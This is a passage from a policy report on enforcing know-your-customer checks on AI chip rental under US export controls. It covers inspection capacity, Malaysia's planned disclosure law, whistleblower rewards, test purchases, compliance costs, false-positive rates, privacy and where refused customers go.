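1,840 × 0.88 ÷ 12 ≈ 135 checks per officer per year

That leaves less than two working days for each check, including travel and paperwork. In that time, an officer might confirm that some servers are in the building, but could hardly trace the owners of all the customers who rent them.

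The annual report gives the number of checks but not how many found a problem. The State Department publishes results for its separate checks on military exports. Fewer than a third of the cases it closed in the 2025 fiscal year were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*. Officials pick many of those cases because something looks suspicious, so the unfavourable share among all exports should be lower. BIS could learn more from its own checks if it chose some at random and published those results separately.

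BIS's staff is growing from a low base. Funded positions across the bureau rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but GAO found in 2025 that it had no long-term plan for how many people it needs. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. According to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the enforcement unit had 299 positions, 25 officials overseas and a budget of $122 million. Kessler asked to increase these to 669 positions, 65 officials overseas and $301 million.

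### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia plans to collect the kind of outside data that a capacity comparison needs. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that companies planning data centres would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of AI chips they bring in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The government also wants to know their power use and the names of their largest cloud customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*.

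The duty would cover only chips under US export controls, and the government expects to introduce a bill in parliament in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The ministry did not yet have details of the data centres' Chinese customers. Some operators may not have these details either, because they supply only the building and power for other companies' servers.

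On 1 December Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. BIS has asked sellers to collect information about data centres and their customers, so each government may hold records that the other needs.

Comparing shipping papers with the equipment in a data centre can expose a false destination. In a 2025 fraud case involving $390 million of servers, investigators found no evidence that the chips had reached the Malaysian data centre named as their destination, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny* (2025). Malaysia now intends to check customs records and shipping manifests to investigate suspected re-exports, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification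 on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*.

Electricity use is a much rougher check. Suppose a data centre imports 10,000 H100s. Each has a rated power of 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling might double that:

10,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 14 megawatts at full load

If the meter shows 7 megawatts, half the chips may have left the country, or all of them may be running at half load. Low readings are common among honest operators. Malaysian data centres used only about half the power capacity they had declared, according to EdgeProp's *Data centres consume only about half declared power capacity*. w.media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers* (2026) reports that Malaysia has begun to require them to use at least 85% of their declared maximum. This should make the declarations more realistic. Tom's Hardware concludes that reliable verification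 would still need physical inventories or a way to track individual chips.

A high power reading may be more useful for customer checks than a low one. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the data centre has declared customers for only 3 million of those chip-hours but draws 14 megawatts all month, somebody else is probably using the chips. That may be the operator itself, so the reading gives an auditor reason to ask who is using them but doesn't prove evasion.

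### Rewards for insiders

An employee may know about a front company that auditors would miss. On 20 May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report export violations to BIS. If original information led to a fine, the informant would get 10% to 30% of the money collected, according to the bill's text in the Congressional Record. On a $252 million penalty, the amount Applied Materials agreed to pay, the reward would be $25 million to $76 million.

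Informants would not have to be US citizens, and they could report anonymously, although BIS could ask for a name before paying. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. It would have to update the informant at least every 90 days. (A statement from the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) gives 30 days, but the text that passed has 90.)

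The bill is less suited to customer checks than to smuggling. Compliance staff are the people most likely to know that a provider ignores its own checks, but the bill generally bars them from a reward for what they learn in that job. They could still qualify if they had reported the problem internally and waited 120 days, or if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation. An evader who rents 2,000 chips could use 5.8 million chip-hours in those 120 days.

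Protection against dismissal would also depend on US courts, which may not help an employee in Johor. In late May the bill was "Held at the desk" in the House, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* page. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

### Entrapment, recognisable tests and foreign providers

Providers may call a test purchase entrapment. In US law, entrapment means that officials induced someone to commit a crime they were not already inclined to commit. An ordinary application with false papers only gives the provider an opportunity to fail. An investigator who offers double the market price and begs a salesperson to skip the paperwork comes much closer to inducement. *Global Shell Games* suggests that such offers are worth testing, but the regulator could use those results only for statistics. After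 a first failure in an ordinary test, it could warn the provider and test it again.

Providers may also learn to recognise the tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. A salesperson could similarly become suspicious of every six-month-old company that asks for 300 chips and then disappears before signing. To prevent this, the regulator has to register some companies a year or more ahead, give them websites and staff, and retire them after a few tests. It also has to watch any risk database that providers share, because one provider's warning about an invented company would spoil the test at all the others. After the test, it should have the entry removed so that it doesn't harm a real person with the same name.

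US investigators usually need a host government's consent to work in another country. They can submit a test application to a foreign provider online, but using false papers may break local law, and a US regulator may have no power to punish a provider that fails the test. BIS could ask chip sellers to supply only data centres that agree in advance to occasional tests and audits. Like the remote-access rule, this would mainly influence providers that plan to buy more chips.

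Joint audits would work better where the host government is willing. Johari has said that Malaysia would tell US officials, if asked, which facilities house particular chips. But he said on 12 November that he could not see which law he would use to investigate Speedmatrix, a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, if it had bought chips for use in its own data centres. By 24 November he was saying that agencies were still verifying the company's activities. A disclosure law that also gave Malaysian inspectors access to customer records would remove some of that doubt.

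### What a test or audit costs

No budget for test purchases of compute providers seems to be public, but BIS's own budget gives a rough price for an investigator's time. Dividing $122 million by 299 positions gives about $408,000 per position, or $1,850 per working day if there are 220 in a year. The other figures are assumptions:

| Check | Working days | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
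| Test of a small online account | 2 | Under $100 | About $3,700 |
| Test with a front company | 20 | $10,000 to set up the company | About $47,000 |
| File and system audit of one provider | 20 | None | About $37,000 |

At these prices, 29 online tests would cost about $107,000 and 29 front-company tests about $1.4 million, or a little over 1% of the enforcement unit's budget. Using each front company to test three providers would save money but make the company easier to recognise.

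Auditing all 117 data-centre projects that Malaysia has approved would cost about $4.3 million and take 2,340 working days, a year's work for more than ten investigators. Some of the sites are still under construction and many may have no advanced chips, so the regulator could start with the sites that import the most of them.

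## Errors, compliance costs and customers who move away

A provider that fears failing an audit or a test purchase can protect itself by refusing more customers. Most of those it refuses will be honest, because honest customers far outnumber evaders.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose providers screen 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are evaders. The check catches 95% of the evaders and wrongly flags 1% of the honest customers. These numbers are invented, and the catch rate is generous, since one commercial system tested by the US Department of Homeland Security accepted 13.8% of fake documents.

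evaders flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95

honest customers flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

share of flags that are right: 95 ÷ 10,094 ≈ 0.9%

An analyst reviewing these flags will clear about 100 honest customers for every evader. After a few weeks, the analyst may start closing cases without reading them properly, and so let through evaders whom the software flagged.

Now suppose providers screen only the 2,000 largest customers, of whom 10 are evaders:

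evaders flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

honest customers flagged: 1,990 × 0.01 ≈ 20

share of flags that are right: 9.5 ÷ 29.4 ≈ 32%

The check is as accurate as before, but evaders now make up 1 in 200 of the customers it screens instead of 1 in 10,000. To get the same share of correct flags when screening everyone, providers would have to wrongly flag only 0.02% of honest customers, down from 1%.

The threshold leaves 90 evaders unscreened. How much this matters depends on what the check is for. If the ten large evaders rent 2,000 chips each and the others rent eight each, the ten have 97% of the evaders' computing power. A high threshold therefore suits export control and oversight of large training runs, but it does little against hackers, who may need only one small server.

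Evaders will also react to the threshold. If five of the ten large evaders split their orders to stay below it, only about 19% of the remaining flags will be correct. A provider that then catches fewer evaders could wrongly conclude that fewer are trying.

A wrong flag does more damage to a large customer than to a small one. At $3 per chip-hour, a three-day delay holds up $432,000 of computing for a customer with 2,000 chips, but only about $1,700 for one with eight. Providers can therefore justify spending days of staff time on each of the 30 or so flags above the threshold. They need a quick second check of a different kind for small customers. If it were as accurate as the first check and its errors were independent of the first's, about 45% of the small customers who failed both would be evaders.

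### What cost estimates count

The US government's cost estimates for similar duties vary widely depending on what they include. BIS has for years estimated that a licence application or similar filing takes 29.4 minutes, which costs $49 at an assumed $100 an hour. But at the same rate, a data centre that needed ten hours to trace the owners of each of its 60 corporate customers would spend $60,000 before filing.

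BIS issued its remote-access rule under a procedure that let it skip the usual notice and comment beforehand (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Data centres and resellers therefore had no formal opportunity to submit cost figures before the rule took effect, though they can still do so during the comment period.

Opponents of cloud KYC often compare it with banking. Michael Daniel, a former Obama administration cybersecurity official, said that customer checks introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the financial industry billions, according to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, estimated the cost for the United States and Canada at $56.7 billion in 2022, but that figure covers all work against financial crime, including monitoring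 payments and screening for sanctions, not just customer checks.

Identifying company owners accounts for a small part of the LexisNexis total. In 2016 the US Treasury estimated the quantifiable costs of its ownership rule for banks at roughly $1 billion to $2.5 billion over ten years. Even the upper figure averages $250 million a year, less than 0.5% of that total.

The number of customers matters even more. With the invented customers above, and assumed prices of $5,000 for a full check and $2 for an automated one, the totals would be:

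| Design | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Full check on everyone | 1,000,000 × $5,000 | $5 billion |
| Full check on the largest customers | 2,000 × $5,000 | $10 million |
| Automated check on everyone, with staff reviewing flags at $300 each | 1,000,000 × $2 + 10,094 × $300 | $5 million |

The automated check is the cheapest, but it might only verify a passport, whereas a full check would trace the company's owners. The comparison with banks can also understate the cost of compute KYC. Banks have had decades to build up trained staff and software, and US law protects them when they share information about suspicious customers. A compute provider starting from nothing may pay more per customer than a bank does.

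### Fixed costs and small providers

Some costs barely depend on the number of customers. Every provider needs someone who understands the rules, a way to store records and a lawyer for unclear cases. Suppose this costs a small provider $500,000 a year and a provider 100 times as large $5 million. Suppose also that both charge $3 per chip-hour and rent out their chips 60% of the time.

| Provider | Yearly revenue | Compliance programme | Share of revenue | Cost per chip-hour sold |
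|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 chips | $7.9 million | $500,000 | 6.3% | 19 cents |
| 50,000 chips | $788 million | $5 million | 0.6% | 2 cents |

If the small provider earns a 10% profit before these costs and can't raise its prices, the programme costs more than half of that profit. Some small providers would sell their businesses or close, leaving customers with less choice and large cloud companies with more of the market.

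Exempting small providers would avoid this but attract evaders to them. The risk is limited for export control, because the remote-access rule already has a threshold. A site with 500 H100s can't exceed it even if restricted companies rent every chip, unless the site is linked to others. The exemption would be riskier if the aim were to stop hacking. Even with an exemption, such a site's chip supplier may demand a full set of customer records.

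If the larger provider lost 2% of its business to a competitor that asked fewer questions, its revenue would fall by about $16 million, more than three times what it spends on checks. Some of those customers would be evaders, but others would just dislike the paperwork or be in a hurry. A provider that introduces checks before its competitors takes this risk alone, which is a good reason to require all providers to start at the same time.

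### The advisory committee's objections

In 2023 the US president's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry representatives, argued against know-your-customer (KYC) checks for cloud customers. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, and Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, led work on its report. The Record reports that the committee expected KYC to do "more harm than good" and approved the recommendations unanimously.

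The committee was responding to a plan for broad identity checks aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers. It argued that the most dangerous hackers, including those working for governments, would easily get round the checks, while demand for false papers would expand the market in identity fraud. Chinese cloud companies could gain customers. Worries about liability and privacy could also discourage companies from sharing information about threats and deter smaller companies from investigating whether hackers were using their networks.

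Supporters of KYC replied that the industry was resisting a basic responsibility. A senior Biden administration official said that responsible companies in most industries know who their customers are, especially when those customers could misuse the service. Mark Montgomery, former director of a congressional commission on cybersecurity, questioned whether anyone in the industry wanted higher standards. Bryson Bort, founder of a cybersecurity company, conceded that checks add a step for attackers without solving the problem. Daniel accepted that national security might justify the expense, but asked whether another way of finding malicious accounts would cost less and require providers to store less personal information.

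None of these replies concerned a threshold for AI computing. Egan and Heim proposed one the following month, and it avoids some of the objections by checking only the few customers who rent enormous amounts of computing power. Microsoft seems to have seen the difference. It had a representative on the committee, yet Egan and Heim credit it with helping to originate the idea of KYC for AI computing.

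| Objection | Checks on every cloud customer | Checks only above a high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers get through | Strong, since a stolen identity may be enough to rent a small server | Weaker for false identities, but still strong for front companies |
| More identity fraud | Plausible, because millions of accounts would need papers | Weak, because there are few such customers and most negotiate with a sales team |
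| Chinese cloud companies gain | Plausible for ordinary servers, which they can easily supply | Limited while they lack advanced chips |
| Less sharing of threat information | Plausible without legal protection | Still applies, because providers must share information to catch split orders |

The committee also warned of friction with allies. This now seems one of its better points, although the friction comes from export controls rather than identity checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that a country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions and a lower status in the US export-control system. The foreign companies involved could be added to the Entity List. Such threats may lead a government to cooperate, or to decide that depending on American chips is risky.

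The committee proposed that, instead of compulsory checks, government agencies and companies work together to find abuse and a joint task force promote better security practices. This could help against hackers, whose behaviour sometimes gives them away, but it would do less to expose a front company that trains a model while behaving like an ordinary customer.

### Privacy

In the invented example, checking every customer creates 10,000 identity files for each evader, most of them about people who will never rent more than a few chips. Checking only the largest customers creates 200, mostly about companies. The people named in those files are mainly directors and owners, whose names may already be in a public register.

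A copy of a customer's passport is still valuable to a thief after the customer closes the account. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age. A compute provider that hires an outside company to check passports creates a similar risk.

The provider can reduce this risk by deleting the passport image after the check and keeping only the result, the date and the name of the company that performed it. An auditor could not then re-examine the passport and would have to rely on test purchases to judge the quality of the checks. That seems worthwhile for small accounts. For a customer renting thousands of chips, the provider should keep the evidence, because a regulator may later need to find out who approved a front company and why.

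Besides a data breach, a journalist or dissident may fear that a government will lawfully demand the provider's records. Encryption doesn't protect the records if the provider holds the key, so the best protection is for the provider not to collect the information. A high threshold for checks spares most individuals from that collection, unless the provider gathers the same information to search for linked accounts.

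### Where refused customers go

Much of the recent demand for rented chips comes from customers that export controls had already barred from buying them, such as the Chinese companies that rented in South-East Asia. National Law Review suggests that renting was more attractive than smuggling because it appeared to be legal. If so, the remote-access rule removes some customers' reason not to smuggle.

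There are signs that smugglers can supply customers whom data centres turn away. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that B300s recently turned up in a data centre used by state-owned China Telecom. Megaspeed reportedly made chip deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia, and Johnson adds that some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed has denied diverting any illegally. Neither report shows that a particular customer turned to smuggled chips after being refused by a data centre, and both concern events that probably began before the rule.

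Chinese chips are another alternative. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says some Chinese AI companies have been combining them with older Nvidia chips. He says this doesn't work for companies competing at the frontier, whose developers still prefer Nvidia. Chinese manufacturers have been unable to keep up with demand, but he thinks that could start to change in 2027. The economist Haishi Li expects the rule to raise costs and slow innovation at Chinese AI companies, while giving Chinese chipmakers the whole domestic market.

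Some Chinese companies can also buy certain American chips legally, so a company that can't rent B300s in Malaysia may be able to buy less advanced chips in China. Licensing conditions published in January 2026 limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

Whether such moves count as a failure depends on the purpose of the checks. If the checks are meant to keep the best chips from Chinese companies, they partly succeed when a customer settles for slower ones. But they fail if they are meant to identify who is training powerful models, because the customer now trains its model where no participating provider can see it.

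Nobody appears to have published figures on what refused customers do next. A provider could count the applicants who leave when it asks for ownership papers, but it can't tell whether they found another supplier or gave up.

### How many providers must take part

Suppose providers worldwide have the equivalent of 10 million H100s for rent, and the providers that apply the checks hold 95% of them. The other providers hold 500,000. If a tenth of those are unrented, an evader could rent up to 50,000 chips without being checked, while a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 7,900 for a year. To bring the number of unrented, unchecked chips below 7,900, providers with more than 99% of all chips would have to apply the checks.

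This calculation assumes that the evader can combine chips from anywhere. Large training runs still work best in a single cluster, so an evader would struggle to assemble 7,900 chips if no provider outside the scheme had more than 500 in one place. For these runs, it matters more that every operator with a large site takes part than how many providers do in total. Better methods of distributed training would make it easier to combine chips from smaller sites. An evader who needs only eight chips can succeed if a single provider anywhere skips the checks.

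Partial participation can still make evasion expensive. The 30% to 50% premium reported in Moonshot AI's negotiations would add $62 million to $104 million to the cost of a $208 million run. A well-funded company might pay the premium, but the same money would buy less computing.

BIS can reach many providers without their consent because nearly all of them want new American chips. If Chinese customers move from Malaysia to a country with weaker controls, the Commerce Secretary can add that country to the five where the chips themselves need a licence. The rule also tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers in countries subject to the licence requirement (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This makes it harder for companies in those countries to replace American chips with chips they design themselves and have made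 abroad.

An operator that has stopped buying chips can resist BIS only until the ones it has age, but BIS has hardly any influence over a Chinese cloud company that uses Chinese chips. If Triolo is right that Chinese manufacturers could begin to catch up with demand in 2027, the checks may affect Chinese customers mostly in the next few years, even if every other provider takes part.
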